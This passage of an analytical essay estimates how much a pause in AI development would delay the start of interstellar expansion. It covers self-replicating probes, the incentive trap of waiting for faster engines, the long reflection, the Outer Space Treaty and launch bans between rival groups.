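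The reply is reasonable for the long run but weaker for the first few years, when there are few robots and they depend on the existing grid and factories. Davidson and Hadshar concede that if one kind of equipment failed to get cheaper, it could hold back all the rest. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces Binder's interview, says that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. But if AI would clear the shortages that hold people back, a decade without it would delay the start of expansion more, so the pass-through from a pause would be higher.

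### The path without further AI

Energy supply sets one lower limit on how long people would take to begin cosmic expansion with the AI they already have. In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (2010), Marc Millis, a former NASA propulsion researcher, projected the growth of energy production and assumed that spaceflight would keep receiving a very small share of it. He concluded that the first interstellar missions were about two centuries away.

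The wait depends heavily on the share of the world's energy that goes to spaceflight. Launching the 500-tonne replicator at 1% of light speed would take just under 1% of the energy the world now uses in a year, so a world that devoted 1% to the launch would already have enough. If spaceflight received a ten-thousandth of the supply, and the supply grew by 2% a year, it would take about 230 years for a single year's share to cover the launch. With a millionth, it would take about 460 years. If the supply instead grew by 10% a year, which an AI-driven economy might manage or exceed, the 230 years would shrink to 47.

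Energy is unlikely to be the hardest part of settling other stars. Nick Beckstead's 2014 review, *Will We Eventually Be Able to Colonize Other Stars?*, found that the people who seemed best informed generally thought settlement would become possible. It found no book or scientific paper arguing that settlement was impossible in principle. Many of the obstacles it lists, such as radiation, short human lives and the scale of a new civilisation, would be easier to overcome with better AI and robotics. The review supports the belief that people will eventually settle other stars, but provides little evidence about when.

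Without machines that can run a settlement alone, people would have to go themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) reports that experiments with sealed ecosystems have had persistent problems, and that a person in an industrialised country typically depends on three to ten hectares of land. A ship for 1,000 people would therefore need the equivalent of 30 to 100 square kilometres. Better farming could reduce the area greatly, but the system would have to work for more than four centuries on a ship travelling at 1% of light speed. The article also judges a self-copying probe to be far beyond present capabilities, so neither approach looks achievable soon.

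Without further advances in AI, the whole project seems to me more likely to take several centuries than one, because no factory has yet copied itself. The project is unprecedented, so the true time could be several times longer or shorter.

Suppose the work would take *W* years for people using existing AI and *L* years with advanced AI. Then *k* is *W*/*L*, and the pass-through is 1 − *L*/*W*. The table shows how much later expansion would start if a pause delayed advanced AI by 20 years and this engineering were the last prerequisite to finish.

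| Time needed without further AI | Delay if advanced AI needs 10 years | Delay if advanced AI needs 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 18 years | 10 years |
| 300 years | 19.3 years | 16.7 years |
| 1,000 years | 19.8 years | 19 years |

The longer people would take to do the work without advanced AI, the more of a pause's length is added to the delay before expansion starts. If they would need 1,000 years, they would complete only 2% of the work during a 20-year pause. Advanced AI would have done that 2% in a few months or a year, so the pause would delay expansion by nearly its full length.

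### If existing AI is enough

Engineers could keep using existing models during most kinds of pause, so *k* should measure how much faster engineering would be with advanced AI than with existing AI, rather than with no AI. If existing AI could triple the pace of engineering and advanced AI could make it ten times as fast, *k* is 10/3 and the pass-through is 0.7. If existing AI could make it eight times as fast, *k* is 1.25 and the pass-through falls to 0.2.

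Existing AI may be able to do a good deal of the work. Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so engineering would probably keep speeding up during a pause, even without new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of spacecraft design consists of such tasks. Specialised software for robots might also improve if the pause stopped only the most capable general models.

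But OpenAI's researchers still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. If people have to direct every project, the number of capable people limits how many projects can run. At Anthropic, about ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress, in a field that suits AI unusually well. It would therefore be surprising if existing models sped up physical engineering eightfold.

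Running the probe is a separate problem from designing it, because a factory light years from help has to recover from faults that nobody foresaw. If it had to take 1,000 steps and got each one right 99% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed about nine times in ten. A well-designed machine can retry most steps, so it need not be perfect, but it has to notice its mistakes. People frequently intervene in OpenAI's longer tasks, which suggests that current agents often miss theirs.

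A slow probe would not need its final software at launch, because a radio message could reach the nearest star centuries before the probe did. Engineers could launch the hardware during a pause in AI development and send better software later, if the probe carried computers powerful enough to run it. They would have to finish the self-copying machinery before launch and trust that someone would eventually send the software.

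## Leaving later in faster probes

Engineers can radio new software to a probe in flight, but they can't give it a better engine. If a probe needs more than four centuries to reach the nearest star, a faster one that leaves decades later could overtake it. A civilisation that expects its engines to improve therefore has a reason to delay launching a finished probe. Waiting would make expansion start later than the engineering requires. A pause in AI development might then add no delay, because it would only use up time the civilisation would have spent waiting anyway.

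### When waiting stops paying

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it. Voyagers who expect a faster ship to overtake them may keep putting off their departure, a problem that Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls an incentive trap. But Kennedy found that after some point, a ship that leaves later also arrives later.

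Suppose a ship waits *w* years and then travels a distance *D* at the best speed available, *v*(*w*). The total time from now until it arrives is

*T* = *w* + *D*/*v*(*w*).

If the available speed grows at a steady rate *r*, another year of waiting costs one year and shortens the trip by a fraction *r* of its length. Waiting pays as long as the trip would take more than 1/*r* years, because the saving is then more than a year. The best moment to leave is when

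*v* = *rD*,

so that the trip takes exactly 1/*r* years. With the distance in light years, *v* is a share of light speed. Alpha Centauri is 4.3 light years away, so if speeds grow by 1% a year, the best plan is to leave once ships can reach 4.3% of light speed and to travel for 100 years. The best trip would also last 100 years for a star twice as far away, but the ship would have to wait until it could go twice as fast.

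| Departure | Speed (share of light speed) | Length of trip | Arrival, compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years early | 1.6% | 272 years | 72 years later |
| 50 years early | 2.6% | 165 years | 15 years later |
| 10 years early | 3.9% | 110.5 years | 6 months later |
| Best date | 4.3% | 100 years | – |
| 10 years late | 4.8% | 90.5 years | 6 months later |
| 50 years late | 7.1% | 61 years | 11 years later |

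Missing the best date by a decade in either direction costs only about six months.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 km per second. Centauri Dreams quotes a passage in which the attainable speed doubles every century, so a voyager who waits 690 years can make the trip in 100, for a total of 790 years. According to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the quickest plan is to leave after about 635 years and travel for 145, for a total of 780.

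(Kennedy gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year. A 145-year trip fits that figure only if speed grows at about half the rate, as it would if the 1.4% described energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Later work treats it as growth in speed and reports a total of 712 years.)

The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knows. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated it from the speeds of past vehicles. The first steam locomotive moved at about one metre per second in 1804, and in 2015 Voyager 1 was leaving the solar system at 17 km per second. Over that period, speed grew 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting makes sense only for trips that would take more than about 22 years.

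Readers who commented on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) thought the trend was poorly founded. Horses and sailing ships were already faster than the 1804 locomotive. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977, so its speed dates from the 1970s, and one reader saw nothing to support exponential growth over the following forty years. Heller only works out what would follow if the trend continued, without claiming that it will. If speeds have stopped growing, a civilisation with a working probe gains nothing by waiting and should launch it at once.

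### Close to the speed of light

The rule *v* = *rD* fails for distant stars. With growth of 4.72% a year, it gives a best speed of more than four times the speed of light for a star 100 light years away.

Heller avoids this by letting the probe's kinetic energy grow instead of its speed. If *E* is the kinetic energy that engineers can give a probe of mass *m*, its speed is

*v* = *c*√[1 − 1/(1 + *E*/*mc*²)²].

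At low speeds, doubling the speed takes four times the energy, so he lets *E* grow at the rate that would match the historical trend in speed. Energy can keep growing at this rate without the probe ever reaching light speed. He then finds the best departure date numerically.

For Alpha Centauri, the correction barely changes the best speed, which is 19.6% of light speed. For a target ten light years away, it lowers the best speed from 46% to 40% of light speed. The best speed reaches half of light speed for targets 13.5 light years away and approaches light speed for very distant ones.

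Breakthrough Starshot's laser-driven sails are meant to reach 20% of light speed. Heller concludes that once probes can travel this fast, there is no point in waiting for faster ones to go to Alpha Centauri. For the other nine systems on his list of nearby bright stars, the best departure dates all fall within the next 25 years, provided the historical growth in speed continues. However, Starshot's sails would fly past their targets, and a self-replicating probe has to stop. The relevant speed for settlement is therefore the highest from which a probe can brake, which may increase much more slowly than flyby speed.

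### Why distant galaxies reward patience

Speed matters far more for travel between galaxies than between nearby stars, because a probe may travel for billions of years while the expansion of space carries its target away. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far a probe could get if it accelerated only at launch and then coasted. They converted the distances into numbers of galaxies using an estimate of 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe.

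| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance reached, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

Going from 50% to 99% of light speed roughly doubles the speed but puts about 36 times as many galaxies within reach.

By comparison, waiting reduces the probes' reach very little. A delay of a million years shortens the greatest distance they can travel by at most a million light years, out of several billion. The number of galaxies within reach falls by less than 0.04% at any of the three speeds, which is too little to show in the table's rounded figures. If the civilisation used the time to make its probes 0.1% faster, it would gain about 0.3% more galaxies at 50% of light speed and over 2% more at 99%.

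A small gain in speed can also repay a long wait by getting the probe there sooner. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a ship that leaves now at speed *v*₁ with one that leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. Over a distance *L*, the later ship arrives first if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

The table shows the longest wait that each improvement would repay, ignoring the expansion of space.

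| Improvement | Alpha Centauri (4.3 light years) | Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million) | A galaxy a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 80% of light speed | 3.2 years | 1.9 million years | 750 million years |
| From 80% to 99% | 1 year | 600,000 years | 240 million years |
| 0.1% faster, starting from 99% | 1.6 days | 2,500 years | 1 million years |

A civilisation aiming for the nearest star should therefore wait at most a few years for an engine that takes it from 50% to 80% of light speed. One aiming for distant galaxies could wait longer than our species has existed and still arrive sooner than if it had left at once with the slower engine.

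These figures are the longest waits that could be worthwhile, and engineers may need far less time. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed has about 39 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one travelling at 50%. If the energy that engineers could supply grew by 1% a year, and brakes improved to match, the wait would be about 370 years.

Physical limits would also eventually end the waiting. A fast probe runs into the thin gas between the stars, which strikes it like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that at 87% of light speed the gas delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. Once engines, brakes and shields are close to such limits, further research adds almost nothing to speed, so the civilisation has no reason to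 keep waiting for faster probes.

### What a pause does to the best departure date

Suppose, with invented dates, that the first self-replicating probe is ready in 2100 and can travel at 1% of light speed. If it leaves at once, it reaches Alpha Centauri in 2530. But if the speed of new probes grows by 1% a year, the probe that arrives earliest is one that leaves in 2246 at 4.3% of light speed and arrives in 2346. Expansion would then start 146 years after the first probe was ready, because of the choice to wait for a faster one.

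The effect of a 20-year AI pause before 2100 depends on what happens to propulsion in the meantime.

| Effect of the 20-year pause | Departure | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2246 | 2346 |
| Propulsion stops improving, and the replicator is 20 years late | 2266 | 2366 |
| Propulsion improves at half its normal pace | 2256 | 2356 |
| Propulsion improves as before, and the replicator is ready in 2120 | 2246 | 2346 |

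If the pause also halts progress in propulsion, engineers reach the best departure speed 20 years later and the whole delay passes through. If propulsion improves regardless, the late replicator still has 126 years to spare and the date stays the same. In general, if speeds grow at a rate *r* without the pause and at a lower rate *r*′ during it, the pass-through is

1 − *r*′/*r*.

This is the same as the earlier result for work that AI speeds up, 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* = *r*/*r*′. If advanced AI would raise the growth of probe speeds from 1% a year to 10%, a pause that kept growth at 1% would have a pass-through of 0.9.

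Work on rockets and lasers could continue under any of the proposed pauses, but advanced AI would probably greatly speed up the design of an antimatter engine or a magnetic brake. A pause could therefore delay the start of expansion even if a civilisation were willing to wait for faster probes. The wait allows extra time only for prerequisites that can be finished late while the engines keep improving.

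Once the replicator has used up all this slack, further delay postpones departure but may hardly postpone arrival. Suppose the replicator would have been ready in 2246, just in time for the best departure date, and a pause makes it 20 years late while propulsion improves as before. The probe leaves in 2266 at 5.3% of light speed and arrives in 2348, only two years late. The pass-through is 1 for the start date but about 0.1 for the arrival date. The arrival figure is the relevant one for someone who counts the loss of starlight at the destination.

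A pause could also make the probes slower without delaying their launch. This would happen if the pause held back propulsion and a government refused to move the date it had fixed for a mass launch. Leaving at 80% of light speed instead of 99% would put more than four fifths of the otherwise reachable galaxies out of reach. Postponing the launch would be much better.

### Reasons to leave before the best date

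In the wait calculation, the civilisation has one ship and no rivals. If there are several groups, any of them might leave early to claim territory first. Kennedy thinks the calculation becomes more important in a race, since a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. Suppose one group launches at 95% of light speed and another follows a million years later at 99%. The second group overtakes the first about 23 million light years out and is first to everything beyond, which is almost all of the reachable universe.

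That result assumes that the early group lets the later one launch and pass, but by then the early group might control the space around the launch site. Sandberg finds that groups with large resources may do best to wait until their technology has matured, because they can then launch faster probes than anyone else. Waiting puts weaker groups at a disadvantage, so competition gives them a reason to leave early and in secret.

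Early settlement could also provide resources for later, faster launches. Sandberg gives the example of a race to a destination 200 light years away. One group has 80% of the solar system's resources and goes straight there at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed, so going straight there would take it 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses the energy it gathers there for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The detour has to last between seven and about 40 years for the poorer group to arrive first.

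This assumes that settlers can use a new star's resources immediately. If they needed 40 years to build industry there, the detour would take about 254 years in all and the poorer group would lose. Over millions of light years, a delay like that would matter little. So a civilisation might gain by settling nearby stars early even if it had no rivals and cared only about distant galaxies.

How much it would gain is less clear. Armstrong and Sandberg see no need to collect energy from other stars, because the solar system could supply enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Extra stars might still help research by powering more computers and larger experiments. But a message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years, so laboratories there would be slow to share results with those at home. If better probes mostly require ideas and tests that one solar system can support,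 there is little reason to hurry to other stars.

Stops along the way can also make up for a slow engine. A probe launched at 50% of light speed can reach about 4.0 billion light years by coasting, but about 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to collect fuel and regain the speed it has lost to the expansion of space, according to calculations Armstrong did for Sandberg's report. That is almost as far as a probe launched at 80% can coast. The earlier table therefore overstates what a civilisation loses by leaving with slow probes, particularly if the probes can build better engines at each stop from plans sent after them.

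A Centauri Dreams reader raised a more practical objection: engines may not improve if everybody waits. Computers became faster partly because sales of the slow ones paid for the next generation. Likewise, building and flying early probes might be the only way to learn how to build later ones. The calculation assumes that speeds will increase whether or not anyone launches, which is doubtful for a technology with no other use. Test flights within the solar system could provide some of the experience, but they could not show how a machine holds up after four centuries in space.

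The simplest solution is to send slow probes early and faster ones later. Kennedy suggests that a civilisation able to make several launches could spread them out, so that early travellers know others will either be there to meet them or follow close behind. Launching a slow self-replicating probe to a nearby star takes so little energy that it would hardly hold back research on better engines. The main drawbacks would be some wasted probes and the risk that early settlers refuse to make way for later arrivals.

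If a civilisation sends both slow and fast probes, expansion starts with the first slow probe, which leaves as soon as the replicator and a modest engine are ready. A pause that delays the replicator then delays the start, because the first launch doesn't depend on faster engines. The fast probes can follow once waiting for better engines no longer helps, and they determine how many distant galaxies the civilisation can eventually reach.

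## Restraint and agreement before settlement

A civilisation with a working replicator and a modest engine could decide not to launch. Several philosophers think it should wait, perhaps for thousands of years, until people know what they want from other stars and how to govern what they send there. If people did wait, the start date would depend on how long they chose to wait, and the technology could arrive later without delaying expansion further, provided it was ready by the end of the wait.

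An AI pause can therefore take place within a period of restraint without further delaying expansion, but only if that period is already running during the pause and everyone able to launch agrees to wait.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity works out what it should aim for before it takes irreversible steps such as settling the stars. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only then act on a grand scale. He suggests reflecting for centuries or more. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists longer proposals, from tens of thousands of years to the million years that MacAskill once mentioned.

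The main reason to wait is that a moral mistake could become permanent. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends a faster version of the idea, points out that settlers who left a few centuries ago might have taken slavery into space, and that settlers today might take factory farming. People in past societies usually believed, mistakenly, that they had avoided such errors.

An honest mistake in moral theory could do just as much harm. *Totalism* ranks populations by their total welfare, so it might favour filling the galaxies with vast numbers of barely happy minds. A *critical-level* view counts only how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold. If those minds are all slightly below it, each one makes the world worse on this view, and vast numbers of them would be disastrous.

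The essay's author thinks that with AI's help, a few years of reflection might bring more progress than humans alone would make in 1,000. That AI would have to be developed first. The author imagines this taking another decade or more and thinks a better decision-maker is worth the wait. MacAskill's version of the reflection also starts late. In a passage quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, he describes a society that already has far more powerful technology and "vast intelligence compared to what we have now".

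If the reflection can't start until advanced AI arrives, a pause in AI development delays expansion by the full length of the pause, whether the reflection lasts five years or a million.

People could begin on some questions now, without more capable AI models. *Space governance*, a profile of the field by the career guide 80,000 Hours, lists several, such as how to allocate property and what an ideal constitution for a settlement would contain. Other questions are harder to make progress on early. For example, future settlers might be digital minds, and it is difficult to study what such minds feel before any exist.

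If AI is as fast as the essay suggests, reflection that people do during a pause would save little time later. Doing 1,000 years of human thinking in five years is a 200-fold speed-up, so AI could match 20 years of human reflection in about five weeks. A 20-year pause would therefore delay the start of expansion by almost 20 years.

One reader of the essay doubts that AI will be able to do this kind of creative reasoning, and expects any reflection to happen at human speed. In that case, if reflection were already under way and expansion had to wait for it, most of a pause in AI development could pass without delaying expansion further. But the same reader thinks long chains of moral reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, and so wants reflection to happen alongside expansion. If others agreed, expansion would not wait for reflection, so reflection would not reduce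 the delay from a pause.

### How the waiting period ends

Suppose, with invented dates, that advanced AI arrives in 2050 and a self-replicating probe is ready in 2060. A 20-year pause moves these dates to 2070 and 2080. The table shows when expansion would start under five kinds of restraint.

| Expansion waits until | Start without the pause | Start after the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2100 | 2100 | 2100 | 0 years |
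| 50 years after advanced AI arrives | 2100 | 2120 | 20 years |
| People answer a question that AI can't help with | 2100 | 2100 | 0 years |
| People answer a question on which AI doubles their pace | 2100 | 2110 | 10 years |
| People answer a question on which AI makes them 200 times as fast | 2060 | 2080 | 20 years |

If AI doubles the pace of reflection, the work left in 2050 would take people 100 years at their old speed. If AI makes reflection 200 times faster, the work left would take people 1,000 years, but AI finishes it in five. The reflection then ends before the probe is ready, with or without the pause, so it does not delay the launch.

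These figures assume that people use the pause to work on the question, but they might not. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but that fewer than five study it with the far future in mind, doing perhaps only one person's worth of full-time work between them. At that rate, nearly all the work would remain after a 20-year pause.

Slow human deliberation doesn't shorten the delay from a pause either, if it can't begin until AI has reached its conclusions. Suppose AI reaches them within a few years and people then take a generation to decide whether they accept them. Expansion would start decades later, but a pause would still delay the start by its full length, because the deliberation would also begin later.

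### Dangers that could spread between stars

Another argument for waiting is that some disasters might destroy a civilisation spread across a whole galaxy. Distance would protect settlements from an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet, but it might not protect them from self-replicating machines programmed to hunt down other settlements. It also would not protect them from *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path.

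Every newly settled star adds another group that might cause such a disaster, on purpose or in a failed experiment. If each of *N* star systems has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 0.1% for a thousand systems and 63% for a million. For a billion systems, the chance of no occurrence is about one in 10⁴³⁴.

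The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, its *p* is zero no matter how many stars people settle. Systems that shared laws or technology would not be independent, and one disaster would not necessarily reach them all. One researcher, who wants to ban interstellar travel until these problems are solved, thinks there is about a 60% chance that they are real and that uncoordinated expansion would make them unavoidable. Many others who have considered the question put the chance much lower.

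Anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to set up a government before the first launch, because it would be hard to impose one later on settlers many light years away. The government would need to travel with the settlers or ahead of them. It would have to recognise every dangerous project, stop it in time and resist overthrow for billions of years. The same researcher thinks this may take a superintelligent system. Expansion would then wait until such a system existed, and a pause in AI development would lengthen the wait.

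Some of the work could go ahead without an agreement. Physicists can use particle accelerators and better theory to study whether vacuum decay is possible, and convincing evidence that it isn't would remove one reason to wait. The danger from self-replicating machines would remain, and it looks more plausible because nothing in known physics seems to forbid them.

The argument may also matter less for the first launch than for later ones. If early probes are slow, faster ships can overtake them and bring a system of government to the settlers, who might accept it. A civilisation worried about these dangers could allow a few slow probes and hold back only the fast mass launch, so that expansion would still start on time.

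### Forbearance about settlers

Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, recommends patience. He accepts that people have an obligation in principle to settle space so that humanity survives in the long run, but he thinks it is not urgent, because settlements will not be an effective way to ensure survival in the foreseeable future. Until they are, he would put scientific exploration first. He also warns that others might exploit the settlers and their descendants, and thinks settlement would be wrong if it reduced people's reproductive freedom.

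Most of this applies to human settlers. A self-replicating probe has no crew to exploit, so a government could accept Schwartz's concerns about settlers and still launch one. His view that science should come first is more relevant to probes, because a machine that turns a planet's surface into copies of itself destroys much of what scientists would want to study there. Telescopes and scientific spacecraft could keep working throughout an AI pause. If expansion had to wait for their results, the pause would delay expansion by less than its full length, but the more AI would have sped up the science, the closer the delay would be to the full length.

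In *What do we need to ask before settling space?*, Schwartz, Wells-Jensen and colleagues (2021) call for a "humanitarian review" of settlement proposals that takes cultural and ethical questions seriously. Reviewers could set general standards at any time, but they can't assess a particular probe until it has been designed. If the design needs advanced AI, that assessment has to wait for the AI.

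Gottlieb (2023) notes in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that the case for settlement as insurance does not require starting now. The case is that a single catastrophe is less likely to kill everyone if people live in several independent places. It might be better to wait until people are wiser or have better engines. The exception is a period of unusually high risk, when the insurance is needed sooner.

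*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that planners should take the risk of mass suffering in space seriously. But it warns that people could give sceptical arguments like Torres's too much weight, and so delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

### Settlements that no government could rule

Governments might hold back for selfish reasons. Gottlieb cites Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggests that a state's furthest territory can be at most about three months away for a message and six months away for an army. From these limits, Gottlieb puts the edge of the governable universe at about six light-months from the centre. Mars is well inside that edge, but the nearest star is more than eight times as far away as the edge. An army travelling at a tenth of the speed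 of light would take 42 years to reach it.

A government that founds a settlement around another star is therefore creating an independent state, and possibly a future enemy, so it may see little reason to pay for the settlement. Waiting would not shorten the distance, so this reluctance might prevent settlement altogether.

But a government reluctant to found colonies could still send machines to gather resources and bring them home. This would waste a great deal of what they gathered, because moving matter between stars takes so much energy, but the government would keep control. If the machines could also copy themselves and move on to further stars, their launch would count as the start of expansion, and the reluctance to found colonies would not have delayed it.

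Advanced AI could also make a reluctant government willing to send settlers. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), says that artificial general intelligence could enforce commitments indefinitely. A government that could send a reliably loyal AI system with its settlers would have much less to fear from them. If it waited for such a system before launching, a pause in AI development would delay expansion by more.

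### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

Existing law would do little to restrain anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 110 parties, including every spacefaring country. Haqq-Misra (2023) went through the treaty article by article in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* to see how it would apply between stars.

The treaty forbids any state to claim territory in space, whether by occupying it, using it or arriving first. It does not forbid landing on other worlds or living there permanently, and Haqq-Misra thinks an interstellar mission could use local resources. States also keep ownership of the objects they launch and of objects built on another world. If this rule covers machines that build themselves, a state might fill a star system with its own property without claiming the territory.

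The treaty's limits on weapons are stricter beyond Earth's orbit than within it. States may use other worlds only for peaceful purposes, and on a strict reading their interstellar missions could not carry any weapons. Another article requires states to avoid harmful contamination. The international committee that sets detailed standards for this has no specific requirements for interstellar missions, although it could add some.

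The treaty's most useful article for anyone who wants restraint makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A company needs its government's authorisation and continuing supervision, so a government could refuse to let a company's probe leave. But it could also approve the launch, and the treaty does not require it to ask other countries first.

Haqq-Misra doubts that a new treaty would fill the gap. He expects, based on the historical record, that major space powers will resist any international body with authority over them, reject compulsory sharing of resources, and stay out of new space treaties. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to make the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but no state able to launch spacecraft has ratified it. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed national laws that support private mining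 in space. Haqq-Misra presents his expectations as a working hypothesis that future politics could overturn. Politics could also weaken existing law, since a state can withdraw from a treaty or ignore it.

80,000 Hours is also doubtful about delaying risky activity in space, because companies want the profits and governments fear that rivals will dominate. It is more hopeful about rules for the very distant future. Any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive until a distant date, so it should care less about what it might gain then. It can show goodwill by giving up a claim to other stars, and lose little that it values. This is a good reason to expect governments to sign early, but a weaker reason to expect them to comply once their probes are nearly ready and the gains no longer look remote.

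### Writing a date into an agreement

Forethought proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. A milder version would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass with little resistance, because few negotiators expect rapid expansion in the next few decades.

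He also wants major new commitments to expire, for example after 20 years, unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Governments started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

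Whether a pause in AI development would delay the end of a ban depends on how negotiators word such a clause. A ban that lasts 20 years from the day of signing would end on the same date with or without a pause. Forethought also suggests agreements that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A pause would postpone both triggers, so a ban of fixed length would end later. Another of Forethought's suggestions is a law that expires after the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation. If a pause limited computing power, the law would last longer.

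A pause might also make an agreement easier to reach. Before anyone knows who will lead in advanced AI, every country has some reason to protect the losers, because it could be one of them. Once the leader is known, the winner has much less reason to do so. Intelsat took nine years to reach its permanent agreements, and a negotiation of that length would fit within a ten-year pause.

An agreement of this kind could delay expansion by more years than the pause lasts. Suppose rivals would launch in 2060 without a pause, but a 20-year pause gives diplomats time to negotiate a ban on launches until 2120. The start then moves by 60 years, or three years for each year of pause (a pass-through of 3). If every year of delay counts as a loss, all 60 count, although the countries that signed the ban presumably thought the extra 40 were worthwhile.

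### The least patient group

Expansion starts as soon as one group launches a self-replicating probe. If *X*ᵢ is the year in which group *i* has the technology and *F*ᵢ is the year in which it stops holding back, then

start date = min over all groups of max(*X*ᵢ, *F*ᵢ),

where "min" means the earliest. Suppose nine groups would wait until 2100 and a tenth would launch as soon as its probe was ready, in 2060. A 20-year pause that applies to everyone moves the start from 2060 to 2080. The patience of the other nine absorbs none of it.

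Agreements to wait are especially fragile when the wait is long. If ten groups could launch and each has a 0.1% chance per year of breaking the agreement, the agreement has a 37% chance of lasting a century. A 10,000-year period of reflection would have even odds of lasting only if the total chance of a breach stayed below about one in 14,000 per year. No international agreement has lasted nearly long enough to show that this is possible.

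The economist Robin Hanson attacks the long reflection on political grounds in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that many small, individually harmless choices often add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, and the reflection might never end. The critic Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that humanity could become safe enough to begin the reflection without making momentous, irreversible decisions.

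Hanson's objection is weaker against a ban on interstellar launches alone, because people would remain free to change almost everything else. Ord wants only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and a launch ban could be one of them.

Enforcing it would still become harder as space industry grew. Today, inspectors could probably watch every site capable of launching a large spacecraft. But a small, slow seed probe takes so little energy to launch that somebody could hide it quite easily in a solar system full of mines and factories.

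A group's temptation to break the agreement depends on what it would gain by going first. The researcher who wants a ban on interstellar travel also argues that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first could end up controlling the solar system. Because a swarm grows exponentially, a small early lead becomes a large one. In the researcher's version of the Mercury plan, a rival who starts four years late needs about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader spent $500 million. The leader might also disguise the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining.

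Critics of this argument doubt that anyone could keep a project on the scale of Apollo secret. They also think rivals with the same technology would all start growing as fast as they could, so nobody would be four years behind. If AI had already given one country an overwhelming lead on Earth, the race in space might not matter. These are good reasons to doubt a secret takeover, but they don't make restraint more likely, because everyone would be rushing.

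The race might still delay the first interstellar launch. A group that sent its best machines to another star would have fewer left for the swarm, and a rival who controlled the Sun's energy could block the laser pushing its probe. Groups that want power therefore have a reason to secure the solar system before expanding beyond it. A single winner could then forbid everyone else to launch and take as long as it liked to decide what to do. But this wait would begin only after advanced AI had built the swarm, so a pause in AI development would still delay expansion.

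If several groups survived the race, they would have more reason to hurry. The researcher guesses that a star system with its own Dyson swarm could defend itself with about a fifth of the resources an attacker would need. If so, a group that settled a star and had time to build a swarm there could usually keep it, and a group that waited would permanently lose stars to its rivals.

A ban with a fixed date might still hold. If it has a one in five chance of holding, and the pause would otherwise delay the start by 20 years, the expected delay falls to 16 years.

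### Deliberating while the ships travel

Competing groups might be able to launch ships while still deliberating about what they want. In an online exchange, an AI alignment researcher discussed how people could keep deliberating while their AI systems compete on their behalf. A questioner worried that if everyone rushes to claim stars before their rivals do, some ships will travel too far apart to ever communicate again, and humanity will lose the chance to decide things together.

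The questioner suggested several ways around this. Humanity could pause before settlement, or finish deliberating and bargaining first. Each ship could instead carry digital copies of human minds, or accurate models of them, to work out on the way what people at home would have agreed. Or the ships could leave at once and wait for cryptographically signed instructions, which their owners would send after deciding.

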